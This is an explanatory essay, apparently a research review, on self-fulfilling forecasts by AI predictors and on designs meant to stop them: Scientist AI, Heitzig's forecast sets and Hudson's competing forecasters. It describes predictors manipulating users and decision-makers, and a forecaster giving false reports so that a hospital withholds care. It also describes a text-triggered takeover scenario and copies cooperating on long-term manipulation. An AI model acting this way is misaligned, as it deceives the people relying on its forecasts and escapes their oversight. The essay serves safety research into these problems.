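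The sceptical argument fails for reinforcement learning on outcomes, because the score depends on what the model's outputs lead to, and training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. Models do become more certain under such training. *UloRL* (2025) reports that entropy fell gradually in three language models as they learned to reason, and that it rose when training skipped the words in correct answers that the model already predicted confidently. This shows that such training can narrow what a model writes. It isn't evidence that the models were choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts, because they were rewarded for correct answers rather than predictable ones.

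### Selection around the training

A predictor can also acquire a preference from outside its own training steps. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces error only in the next round.

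Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never came to give the inflated prediction. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as how fast they learn. The loss function stayed the same, but in large populations the learners often gave the inflated prediction. Those that happened to give it did better because they had easier numbers to predict, so the procedure copied them.

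Another test, which didn't use a population, gave a learner a point in each round if it had cooperated in the previous round, and took away half a point if it cooperated in the current one. A learner that counts only its current reward should never cooperate. Q-learning set up to count only the current reward still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate in the same rounds that it received the point for cooperating earlier, and the algorithm credited that point to the current action.

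Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions change what users like and who keeps using the service. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. This extra shift appeared only in learners with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it can benefit from changing its users. To prevent this, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests, but not in the recommender.

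The learners were tiny, and the researchers had deliberately built in the incentive. But similar selection could easily happen in practice. A company that released several forecasting models and kept the one whose public forecasts came true most often would favour models that make their forecasts come true, even if it had trained each one on old data. Treutlein and Hudson give the related example of an automated search that compares training settings by total loss over a period of use.

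### A learner gets no free knowledge of itself

A separate reason for doubt is that a predictor may not recognise its own forecasts. In 2019 Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, published a parable about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that learns to predict anything. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine would probably be a "dualist". Its picture of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but it would treat it like any other object. A learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself as it would in any other data. People likewise have to study their brains to understand them.

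Maxwell also pointed out that a predictor can't use its answer as an input, because it hasn't produced the answer yet. Suppose a famous stock analyst drafts a column saying that a company is overvalued, then realises that publishing it would make investors sell, so the company would no longer be overvalued. The analyst then looks for a different column that would stay true after publication. A program that only turns data into a forecast doesn't perform this additional check unless somebody builds it in or the program learns it.

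Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. If the data contain enough about the predictor that it has to model itself, storing its way of predicting twice, once for making predictions and once as a fact about the world, would be wasteful. A simpler model would use the same machinery for both, and so would identify itself with the predictor in its world model. Maxwell objected that training data don't usually describe the model, and compared the argument to expecting a compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger answered that his argument concerns the simplicity of the trained model, and that a system like GPT-2, an early language model, learns nearly everything about how it predicts.

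Hubinger's argument is plausible, but it depends on whether representing itself helps the model predict the data. Shared machinery would also make it easy for a model to predict what a system like itself would say, but the model would need a further step to recognise that people are about to read the answer it is now producing.

Lukas Finnveden traced much of the disagreement to the kind of training. He agreed that a predictor trained on fixed data would probably be a dualist. But if developers let it make forecasts in the real world and scored it on what happened next, he expected training to favour models that found self-consistent forecasts, at least if the procedure tried random changes until something worked. Maxwell said that this sounded more like reinforcement learning and was not the design he meant. Finnveden replied that developers might set up such training while believing they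 were doing ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. This worry is realistic because the loss function would look the same in both cases.

Demski questioned whether there is a clear line between searching for a fixed point and reaching one by accident. Suppose a person often asks the machine what they will do next, and often does what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make the behaviour more regular still. Eventually the process reaches a fixed point that neither the person nor the machine was searching for. A machine that learned to anticipate this process might predict the fixed point immediately.

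### Self-fulfilling forecasts without self-awareness

Maxwell later accepted that a predictor could reach self-fulfilling forecasts without recognising itself. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, he described three ways this might happen:

- **Belief in a reliable predictor.** The machine may know only that a certain predictor is always right. It drafts a story about the future in which that predictor forecasts X, and works out that people's reactions would lead to Y instead. Since the predictor is always right, the machine changes the forecast in its story to Y and works out the reactions again. It stops when the forecast and the outcome agree.
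- **Nested simulations.** The machine simulates itself, as in Hudson and Treutlein's example, until one of the nested copies runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy above it predicts what would happen after a crash, and each higher copy predicts how people would react to the prediction below, which takes it one step closer to a fixed point.
- **Repeated questions.** People ask the same question again and again, and each new forecast takes account of how they will respond to the last one, until the answers stop changing.

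The first of these works just as well if the reliable predictor is another machine, so keeping a system ignorant of its own existence wouldn't prevent it. Maxwell conceded in reply to a reader that this wasn't certain to happen, because changing a story to make its forecast fit the outcome can make other parts of it less plausible. A self-consistent story would still be among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find it.

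A comment on the original post gave a more disturbing example. Suppose the machine predicts that "the metal box on your desk" will always make whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The box is the machine itself, but its model of the world doesn't include this fact. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for 100 years. Their chance of survival depends on how hard you try to protect them, which depends on the box's answer. A low probability would lead you to keep more records on paper and need more paperclips. The machine therefore predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. Because that probability is self-fulfilling, it is also the correct answer, so the machine gives it.

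This machine has no goal involving paperclips and only reports what it believes. Its false belief about the box becomes true because the machine acts on it. The example assumes a very odd starting belief, which ordinary experience of the box might have corrected before anyone asked the question. But if the box's answers had all been self-fulfilling, they would have been accurate and given the machine no reason to revise its belief.

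### What happens when nobody chooses

Even a predictor that never chooses can do badly. Armstrong showed this in the 2019 post on sequence predictors by simulating an oracle that repeatedly gives a number between −5 and 5. The outcome depends on that number, plus some random noise, and the loss is the squared difference between the number and the outcome. The two fixed points are −2, where the noise is small and the expected loss is 1, and 4, where the noise is large and the expected loss is 16.

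Armstrong's "deluded" oracle ignores its own influence. Its first forecast is a random number, and each later forecast is the average of all outcomes so far. Of 1,000 runs, 69.3% settled at 4, with a loss of 16, and the other 30.7% got stuck at −5, the lowest number allowed, with a loss of 9. None settled at −2, because outcomes near that point drift away from it, much like the 60% forecast in the bank-run example. The oracle's average loss was lower during learning than after it had settled.

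Oracles that did choose were more accurate. One tried all 11 whole numbers, then kept giving the one with the lowest average loss. It settled on −2 and −3 about equally often, and both have an expected loss of 1. Another tried 101 numbers and found a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss was zero. Armstrong had added this region to represent answers that score perfectly by hacking the system or tricking its users.

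Armstrong drew the curve by hand to produce all these behaviours, so the percentages are not evidence about real systems. They mostly reflect where the runs began, since 30% of the possible starting numbers lie below −2. But the simulation does show that an oracle can be unsafe without choosing. The oracle that ignored its influence had no preference for any outcome, yet it drove the outcome to values where its forecasts were poor.

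A predictor that doesn't choose can also favour some self-fulfilling forecasts over others. Another commenter on Maxwell's post described a case in which B always follows a forecast of B, but A follows a forecast of A only 99% of the time, and B happens otherwise. The predictor assumes that its forecasts have no effect, and learns only how often each outcome occurs. If it starts at 70% for A, as in *Predictors as Agents*, A happens 69.3% of the time. It then lowers its forecast to 69.3%, which makes A rarer still. If it matches the latest frequencies in every round, A's share halves after 69 rounds and eventually disappears.

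The 70/30 split in the retraction is stable only because both forecasts fulfil themselves completely. If one did so more reliably than the other, learning from outcomes would favour it, even without search or any reward for influence. This differs from the preference that *Predictors as Agents* first described, because learning could favour B even if B were much harder to predict in detail than A. The effect could still matter a great deal to the people affected.

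### Keeping answers away from the labels

Developers can avoid most of these feedback loops by controlling which outcomes they train on. A commenter in one online exchange argued that the problem is one of careful credit assignment, or choosing what training rewards the model for. If people read a forecast, act on it, and then train the model on whether it came true, they encourage self-fulfilling prophecies. Developers can avoid this by training only on forecasts that nobody sees until the events have happened. The counterfactual oracle is based on this idea, and the consequence-invariant training proposed by Bengio and colleagues has a similar aim.

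The reply was that a superintelligent model could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling answers exist, even if it had never seen one in training. Suppose such a model, asked to complete a piece of text, considers that a hostile AI might have taken over, studied the model, and filled the solar system with copies of one completion designed to turn the model hostile when it reads it in its own output. If that completion is much more likely than any other, the model predicts it, writes it, becomes hostile and carries out the takeover it predicted. The first commenter found this far-fetched and considered ordinary worries about AI agents much more compelling.

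The scenario is far-fetched because the model has to give a lot of weight to a takeover it has no evidence for. The scenario also doesn't contradict the first commenter's claim, which was about what training encourages. But the reply is right that a model may understand its influence on events without ever having gained from it in training.

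## Designs that take the choice away from the predictor

Even if training never teaches a predictor to prefer one self-fulfilling answer to another, something still has to determine which answer people get. In three recent designs, something other than the predictor makes that choice. Bengio and colleagues use separate code with written rules, Heitzig uses a mathematical definition, and Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* leaves the choice to the person who acts on the forecast. In all three designs, people still read the answer and react to it.

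### A model's own answer is not evidence

Bengio and colleagues adopt the rule that a model should not treat its own outputs as evidence about the world. They borrow it from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), whose simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize, which is true as long as the expert is the one who opens it.

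Now suppose the model has to open a box itself and has no information about where the prize is. It forecasts that the expert would be equally likely to open either box, so it picks one at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true chance is still 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

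To prevent it, they distinguish observing a choice from setting it. In causal notation, do(a) means that something outside the usual chain of causes has set the value a. If a is the choice of box 1, then

P(prize in box 1 | a) = 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(a)) = 1/2.

An intervention can change the model's beliefs about what comes after the choice, but not about what came before it.

The error can persist even when the model gets feedback. In another example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries a machine and loses. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice counts as six-to-one evidence that the machine is the best. Together, the choice and the loss double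 the odds the model gives to this machine being the best, compared with any other.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with each method. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it found the best machine in one run and mostly played a bad one in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run. A chatbot can make the same mistake by treating its own reply as if a well-informed person had written it. The effect is small unless the rest of the conversation lacks information the model needs.

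Training a model to avoid this is harder than stating the rule. One method, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, has the model forecast the expert's next move and then make its own. The expert says what they would have done, training scores the model's forecast against that, and the interaction continues from the model's move. The expert must be available during training. A recording can't replace the expert because it contains only what followed the expert's move, and another recording that starts with the model's move might come from an expert who knew something different. More recordings don't solve this, and Ortega and colleagues left it as an open problem. It matters for language models because their training text consists of such recordings.

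### The Scientist AI predictor

Bengio and colleagues' system, Scientist AI, has a predictor, Q, that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Developers train Q to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting beliefs about how the world works and a fixed body of data. The data separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what people said. An article claiming that a drug works counts as evidence that its author made the claim, and Q must estimate separately whether the drug works. This is meant to keep Q from merely imitating what people write.

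To estimate the effects of an answer, the system queries Q(y | x, do(answer = q)), the probability of y given x if the system releases the number q. In the bank-run example, y is the run, and the correct reply for q = 50% is 47.6%. Each q has one correct reply, so the training target is unique even when several released answers would be self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the predictor to handle such queries partly by adding data from toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes.

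Under consequence-invariant training, developers do not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its released answers bring about. This rule applies to the choice between saved versions of the model as well as to the loss function, so developers could not keep whichever version made its public forecasts come true most often. Events after a release may enter the data for a later predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

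A stricter, mathematical version of the requirement applies when the starting beliefs treat two futures as equally likely and the two can be swapped without changing anything about the past. Training must then treat a predictor the same way as its counterpart with the two futures swapped. An objective that rewarded a predictor for making a future coin land heads would fail this test, because swapping heads and tails would change which predictors it favoured. Bengio and colleagues concede that the requirement is difficult to check from a predictor's behaviour, but they think developers could design an objective that satisfies it.

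Code outside the predictor, which they call the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for an answer that the predictor would still give after taking its release into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

If several numbers satisfy this condition, the scaffold must choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank-run example, a rule that counted a run as harm would pick 10% over 60% and 90%. If no number satisfies the condition, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the traffic example, this would be 50%, which is still off by 40 percentage points.

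The scaffold can also withhold an answer. It compares the predicted log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by a set threshold or more, it releases nothing. When harm is unlikely, a threshold of 0.7 blocks any answer that would at least roughly double its chance.

Releasing 10% to avoid a bank run is still a decision about the bank, but this design lets people read the rule behind it. However, the rule relies on the same predictor's estimates of harm, so it is only as good as those estimates.

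### What the safety bound covers

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. By "dangerous" they mean that, even with the scaffold withholding risky answers, using the predictor would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount, compared with never answering. The ideal posterior is the judge of this. At every step of training,

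chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The predictors that random initialisation could produce before any training can be grouped by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were a million, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

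The proof is short, and the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users might require it to approve 100 bad replies to each. If 1% of the predictors in a group made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

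This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors could easily have a common cause, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm. R would then be at least as large as the share of predictors with that tendency, which might not be small.

The argument for a small C is that training has no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if it rewarded a trait that happened to be common among them. Nobody can currently compute C or R. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

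The safety case also assumes that the ideal posterior would be safe across a series of answers, and that nobody has rigged the data or the starting beliefs. It doesn't cover misuse or harm from honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for such a system rather than a finished design, and they don't provide a complete method for separating facts from claims.

The bound covers a single predictor, and interacting predictors are left to future work. This is a serious gap, because two counterfactual oracles, each of which ignored its own influence, still had three possible pairs of self-fulfilling forecasts.

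### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig wants the system to report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. The obvious requirement, that the event's actual probability lie within the set once the system announces it, allows too many sets. The full range from 0 to 100% always qualifies, and in the startup example so do the single forecasts 10% and 90%. Asking for the smallest set wouldn't settle the choice between 10% and 90%, because each is a single probability.

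Heitzig therefore adds a requirement based on how people might use the set. Someone who hears "10%, 20% or 30%" might decide that only 20% and 30% are plausible and act on those. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after people act on the set C, and let f(∅) be its probability if the system gives no answer. A set is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

A strongly self-consistent answer is a set of exactly the probabilities that can result when people act on some subset C′ of it. The empty set is a subset of every set, so every such answer contains the no-answer baseline f(∅).

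The system reports the smallest such set, called the least fixed point. One always exists, by a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski. The theorem requires only that enlarging a set never removes anything from the set of reactions, which is true here because a larger set contains all the parts of the smaller one. Unlike the 1954 argument for correct public forecasts, the theorem doesn't require people's reactions to be continuous. If the forecast has no effect on the event, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

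To find the smallest set, start with nothing and keep adding the reactions to every part of what has been found so far. In the startup example, the chance of success is 40% if the founder gets no answer. She and her investors react to the middle of whatever range they hear, but a wide range unsettles them and pulls the chance back towards 40%. The first step gives 40%. Announcing 40% lowers the chance to 31%, so the second step gives 40% and 31%. The third step looks at every part of that set:

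| What people act on | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No answer | 40% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 31% | 23% |
| 31% and 40% | 27% |

The set now contains 23%, 27%, 31% and 40%. Heitzig continued the process by computer on a fine grid and found that the resulting set fills the range from 10% to about 26%, with scattered points from there up to 40%. It includes the self-consistent forecast of 10% but not 80% or 90%, because forecasts that start from 40% never rise past 80%.

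If the system may report only unbroken ranges, the answer becomes 10% to 40%. Heitzig proves a general version of this result under three conditions. A higher single forecast must never make the event less likely, the reactions must change without jumps, and the reaction to a range must lie between the lowest and highest reactions to the single numbers in it (no overshoot). The answer then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that people would reach by repeatedly asking for a forecast and reacting to it. The startup example breaks the no-overshoot condition, because an unsettled founder is drawn back towards 40%, but its smallest range is still 10% to 40%.

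Heitzig also gives an even-handed version, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For the startup, this set is the whole range from 10% to 90%. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

The choice between versions affects the founder's chance of success. In Heitzig's model, that chance is about 22% after she hears "10% to 40%" and about 41% after she hears "10% to 90%". Whoever picks the version makes this choice instead of the predictor, possibly without knowing whether it will help or hurt a particular company.

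The smallest range also depends on the baseline, the estimate of what happens without an answer. If the baseline were 79%, the range would be 10% to 79%, but at 81% it would be 81% to 90%. A small error in the estimate could therefore turn a pessimistic report into an optimistic one.

In practice, a network would estimate how people would react to each possible report, and a separate search would use these estimates to find the answer. Training would grade the network only on accuracy. But only the report the system makes has an outcome to compare with, a difficulty Heitzig lists as an open question. In the table above, the answer depends on reactions to forecasts, such as 31%, that nobody announces. A predictor that slanted those estimates could still influence the report without anyone finding out.

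Heitzig presents the method as a possible rule for the Scientist AI scaffold to use when several answers satisfy its condition. The rule doesn't quite fit the scaffold, because it produces a set of numbers and the scaffold releases only one. Their results can differ even when only one answer satisfies the condition. In the earlier example where a coin decided whether the model forecast its own word, the scaffold would release 40%, the only self-consistent forecast. If no word appears when the model gives no answer, the baseline is 20%, and Heitzig's rule gives a range of 20% to 40%.

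### Making predictors compete

A public forecast affects events through what people do after reading it. A decision-maker can therefore list her possible actions and ask the forecaster what would happen after each one. If the list is complete, the forecast for an action can't change what happens once she has taken that action. But the forecaster can still steer her towards the action whose outcome is easier to predict, as in the example of the manager with two plans.

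*Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive-care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The best-scoring forecast for these patients is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that they don't get the extra care.

Suppose the hospital instead asks for separate forecasts with and without extra care and picks the option with the lower chance of death. An honest forecaster reports 20% with extra care and has an expected Brier loss of 0.16. A forecaster that reports 90% without extra care and 95% with it has an expected loss of 0.09. The hospital withholds the care, so nobody discovers that the 95% was false.

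Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and subtract the average of the others' scores from each one's own. If the hospital chooses an option that makes deaths easier to predict, everyone's score improves equally and the differences stay the same. For each option, the hospital goes by the most favourable forecast that anyone gives. This ensures that one forecaster can always profit from correcting a shared error that would lead to the wrong decision:

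- If both say that patients with extra care have a 95% chance of dying, the hospital withholds it and both score zero. If one switches to the true 20%, the hospital provides the care, and that forecaster wins by 0.75², or about 0.56.
- If both say that patients without extra care have only a 5% chance of dying, the hospital again withholds it. If one switches to the true 90%, the hospital still acts on the other's 5%, and the honest forecaster wins by 0.85², or about 0.72.

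Hudson proves that honest reporting is always an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong, although no forecaster gains by making them wrong.

The theorem assumes a finite list of actions and at least two forecasters, all of whom know the true probabilities for every action. It also assumes that each forecaster maximises its own relative score while treating the others' reports as fixed. A second theorem shows that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can guarantee the result, so the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

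The decision-maker can compare the forecasts herself, so she never has to write down what she values. One earlier solution was to reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome was, which requires a way to measure that. Another was to choose at random, giving every action on the list some chance of being taken, including terrible ones. Hudson also uses some randomness to get honest forecasts for actions that aren't taken, but only among actions the decision-maker would be willing to risk.

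The most demanding assumption is that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster's lead over a rival is the square of the rival's error. If the rival knew nothing and always said 50%, it would be off by 40 percentage points for patients without extra care and by 30 for those with it. The informed forecaster would then lead by 0.16 if the hospital withheld the care and by 0.09 if the hospital provided it, so the forecaster would again gain by arguing against the care.

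The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a diner asks about restaurants but not about dishes, a forecaster could influence which dish they order and so make the meal easier to predict. A detailed list can be long, but Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search it by repeatedly comparing two halves. A million actions would take about 20 comparisons.

Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions that looked better. Hudson deliberately allowed the training to reward predictors for influencing the decision.

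Without competition, the predictors became the most accurate about the action the decision-maker took, because they steered her towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. They did so whether a predictor competed against an exact copy of itself or a version with some of its internal connections randomly switched off.

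In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition between two slightly different versions reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the reward. The environment was tiny and artificial, but it contained the incentive the method is meant to cancel.

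### When the event is the model's own word

None of the three papers works out the case of pure self-prediction, so the calculations below apply their definitions to it. As before, a model outputs a probability p, and a program prints A with probability p and B otherwise.

In the Scientist AI design, Q(A | x, do(answer = q)) = q for every q. Every answer satisfies the scaffold's condition exactly, so the scaffold can't choose one by applying the condition or by looking for the closest match. It can choose by predicted harm if A would begin a recipe and B a threat. If both words are harmless, it needs another rule, such as a default of 50%. People can at least inspect that rule more easily than a preference hidden inside a network.

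In the design's formal language, a question can't refer directly to its own answer, because statements about answers always belong to a higher level than the questions they answer. The problem remains because the program turns the released number into a printed word, an ordinary event that the predictor can be asked about.

Bengio and colleagues discuss an example close to this case. A marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. When the released forecast is between 25% and 75%, the marker's chance of moving right equals that forecast, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. If left and right are otherwise alike, a consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts on the two sides of the starting point. Its forecast must be 50% at the start, and if it is 30% three steps to the right, it must be 70% three steps to the left.

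Such a predictor can't push the marker towards a point on the right from every position on the line. But the requirement still allows the forecasts of 30% and 70%, which push the marker back towards the starting point from both sides, so it limits the predictor's choice but doesn't fully determine it. The requirement also helps only when the possible outcomes are interchangeable, and a recipe and a threat are not. The design imposes the requirement on the training process, so an imperfectly trained predictor may still violate it.

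Under Heitzig's rule, every individual forecast is self-consistent, so the even-handed answer is always the whole range from 0 to 100%. That range favours no forecast, but it is uninformative, and the program still has to draw a word somehow.

The smallest answer is the baseline, the probability a that results when no answer is given. If the program draws its word using some probability within the reported range, so that there is no overshoot, then announcing a also leads to a. The set containing only a is therefore strongly self-consistent, and no smaller set is. The same holds for whole pages of text, where the smallest answer is the distribution over pages that would result without an answer.

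But it isn't clear what the baseline means when the question is about the answer itself. It depends on what the program does when the model gives no answer:

| If the model gives no answer | Baseline for A | Smallest answer |
|---|---|---|
| The program tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% |
| An older model picks the word, choosing A 70% of the time | 70% | 70% |
| The program prints nothing | 0% | 0% |

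In the first two cases, the new model adds nothing to what the coin or the older model would have done. In the last case, the printed word depends on which word the question asks about. The answer is 0% whether someone asks how likely A is or how likely B is, and the program then prints the other word.

The rule removes the predictor's freedom to pick among self-consistent answers, but the predictor may still have to estimate the baseline. If the true baseline is 50% and it reports 90%, the system will announce 90%, and the announcement will make that figure accurate, so developers can't detect the error from the outcome. They could set the baseline themselves, or check it by hiding the answer in some randomly chosen cases, as the counterfactual oracle does.

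Hudson's theorem doesn't apply directly, because it requires that forecasts no longer affect the outcome once the decision-maker has picked an action, and here the forecasts set the chance of the outcome. Suppose two predictors compete and the program uses the average of their forecasts. Under the Brier score, both forecasts are always equally far from the true chance, so both predictors score zero and neither has a reason to prefer one forecast over another. If the program uses only the first predictor's forecast, the first gains by making its forecast as different as possible from the second's, while the second gains by matching the first, so the first is rewarded for being unpredictable to its rival.

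A decision-maker can make the theorem apply by treating "print A" and "print B" as two actions and asking what would follow from each. The predictors can then compete to describe the consequences, and she picks the word. This works in principle, but she is no longer asking for a prediction of the model's own output. Choosing a page of 200 text fragments this way, with 50,000 possibilities for each, would take about 3,100 comparisons.

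Developers could most easily satisfy the assumption of equal knowledge by having a model compete against a copy of itself. But the theorem also requires the model to treat the copy's report as fixed. Suppose both falsely report to the hospital that extra care leads to a 95% chance of death, and both score zero. If the model treats the copy's report as fixed, it can raise its expected score above zero by correcting its own. If it instead predicts that the copy will make the same correction, its expected score stays at zero, and it has no incentive to report accurately.

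## Does a predictor treat its own answer as evidence about others?

The remedies so far mostly deal with the effects of an answer once people have read it. But an answer can also be evidence about other answers without causing them. If two copies of a model receive the same question, they will probably give the same answer. It matters a great deal whether a predictor takes this into account when it chooses an answer. The dispute over whether it should goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

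### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle now called Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers you two boxes, A and B. You can take both boxes or only box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. It has already made its prediction and filled the boxes.

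Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about your payoff. Suppose the being is right 99% of the time. If you take only box B, you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, you can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking only box B, as it would for any being that was right more than 50.05% of the time.

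Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it causes. The million is either in box B or it isn't, and you can't change that now. However likely it is to be there, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking box B alone, so the theory recommends taking both. Its critics point out that people who take only box B usually get the million. Its supporters reply that a friend who could see inside box B would always advise you to take both.

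Evidential reasoning looks worse in another puzzle. A perfect predictor sends you a letter demanding $100 million. It sends the letter only if either there is a scandal that will cost you $150 million or you will pay, but not both. Paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying, although the payment can't prevent a scandal. Causal decision theory recommends refusing. So does functional decision theory, a newer proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which recommends following the general rule for responding that would work out best. People who always refuse never pay, and they get the letter only when there is a scandal anyway. In Newcomb's problem, however, functional decision theory gives the same answer as evidential decision theory.

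### Two predictors and two markets

A forecasting version needs two nearly identical predictors. Each receives a question about a different market, whose traders read only the other predictor's announcement. If they read "crash", the market crashes with probability 0.99. If they read "calm", it stays calm with probability 0.7. To keep things simple, each predictor can announce only "crash", which counts as a 99% forecast of a crash, or "calm", which counts as a 30% forecast. Neither can affect the market it is forecasting. The expected log losses, in nats, are:

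| Own announcement | If the other says "crash" | If the other says "calm" |
|---|---|---|
| "Crash" | 0.056 | 3.227 |
| "Calm" | 1.196 | 0.611 |

An evidential reasoner expects the other predictor to give the same answer it does, so it compares an expected loss of 0.056 for "crash" with 0.611 for "calm" and says "crash". If both reason this way, both markets almost certainly crash. If both had said "calm", their forecasts would have been just as honest, and each market would have had a 70% chance of staying calm. This is the same preference for predictable outcomes as in the scoring examples, but here neither predictor influences the outcome it is scored on. The predictors don't have to be perfect copies, because "crash" has the lower expected loss for an evidential reasoner as long as it thinks they are more than about 79% likely to agree.

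A causal reasoner takes the other's answer as fixed but doesn't know what it is. It should say "crash" if it thinks the other is more than about 70% likely to say "crash", and "calm" otherwise. In Newcomb's problem, the causal reasoner could ignore the chance that the million was there. Here its answer depends on its estimate of the other's answer, and the best evidence for that is what it expects to say itself. Answering a question about a market therefore involves self-prediction again.

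Suppose a causal reasoner starts out 60% confident that a system like itself would say "crash". That is below the 70% at which "crash" becomes the better answer, so it leans towards "calm". Once it notices this, it expects the other predictor to lean the same way, which makes "calm" look better still. If it had started at 80%, the same reasoning would have led it to "crash". The causal reasoner's answer therefore depends on its first guess, whereas the evidential reasoner picks the more predictable of the two self-consistent outcomes.

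Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the model's answer as an intervention, which stops the model from updating on that answer after giving it. This doesn't settle whether the model treats its answer as evidence about the other's, because the model still needs some estimate of the other's answer beforehand.

### Copies in the past and in the next run

This kind of reasoning weakens the remedy of asking only about the past. A forecast can't change last year's events, but it can be evidence about what a similar model said last year. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this could happen even if the model doesn't exist in the forecast world, as long as similarly trained models do. If the model predicts that its answer will match theirs, it can be most accurate by giving an answer that would be self-fulfilling if they all gave it. They consider this essentially the same as an ordinary self-fulfilling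 prophecy, and it is another reason they want the forecast world to contain no powerful AI.

Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle acausal if it considers every dependence between its answer and the world, including what the answer reveals about similar systems. A causal oracle identifies itself with exactly one system and considers only the effects of that system's answers. They think a causal oracle is more likely to make overt self-fulfilling prophecies at critical moments. They think an acausal oracle is more capable of subtle, long-term manipulation because it could cooperate with past and future copies of itself, and they consider it the more dangerous kind.

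Such cooperation could also undo the benefits of myopia, in which a predictor cares only about the accuracy of its current answer. Hubinger and colleagues consider developers who repeatedly feed a model's output back into it. The model might make early answers bland so that later text is easier to predict. As an invented example, suppose there are ten runs, and a bland answer adds 0.1 nats to the loss on its own run but takes 0.2 nats off the next. A myopic model that knew it was on the first run would gain nothing from being bland. But if all ten answers were bland, every run after the first would benefit from the previous answer, and the average loss would fall by 0.08 nats.

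A footnote in the proposal suggests that even a myopic predictor might therefore adopt the habit of answering blandly, if it were unsure which copy it was or willing to cooperate with the others. But neither condition is enough, because the previous run's text is already in the prompt when the model answers, and a bland answer can't make that text easier to predict. The habit makes sense only for a model that chooses a general rule and sticks to it after reading its input, as functional decision theory recommends.

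Hudson and Treutlein hope training will produce causal oracles by default, but concede that a capable acausal oracle would do equally well on historical data.

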